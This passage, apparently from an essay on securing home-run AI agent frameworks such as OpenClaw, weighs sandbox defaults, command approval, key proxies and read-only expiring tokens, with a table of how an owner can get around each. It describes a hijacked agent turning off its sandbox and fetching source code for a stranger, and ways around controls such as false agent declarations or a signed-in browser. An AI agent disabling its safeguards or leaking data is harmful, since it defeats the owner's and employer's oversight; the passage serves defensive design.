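Defaults also protect the owner from the agent. Even if the owner can turn off the sandbox, a hijacked agent shouldn't be able to, so changing security settings should require a password or a person at the keyboard. A framework can enforce this rule because its developers and the owner want the same thing.

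Frameworks could also warn people who haven't thought of their agent as a work tool. OpenClaw, for example, could show a message when someone connects an account at a company's domain or installs the node software on an employer-managed computer. The owner could click past it, but the employee in the example household meant no harm and might well have stopped.

| Requirement | Who enforces it | Can the owner of a home-run agent get around it? |
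|---|---|---|
| Approval before commands run | The framework | Yes, by changing a setting |
| Sandboxing | The framework or the operating system | Yes, unless the employer manages the computer |
| Real keys only in a proxy | Whoever runs the proxy | Yes, if the owner runs it |
| Declaring that it is an agent | The agent's developer, and services that refuse undeclared agents | Yes, by sending a false description |
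| Read-only access or an end date on a token | The service that issues the token | Not with that token, but a signed-in browser has no such limits |
| Administrator approval for apps | The service, on the employer's instructions | Not through an app, but again through the browser |

The service that issues the token can enforce limits more reliably than the agent framework can, because it checks every request on its own computers. If the household's repository token is read-only and expires after 30 days, the owner can rewrite all of OpenClaw and the repository will still reject changes to the code. After the token expires, the repository will reject every request made with it. The same limits apply to anyone who copies the token or takes over the agent. The service doesn't need to know which framework sent a request, so the limits also cover future agents.

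The service can't determine why someone wants the data. A read-only token that lets the agent fetch source code to investigate a failing build also lets a hijacked agent fetch that code for a stranger. Once the code is on the home computer, only the limits there can stop it from going further, and the employee controls those limits.
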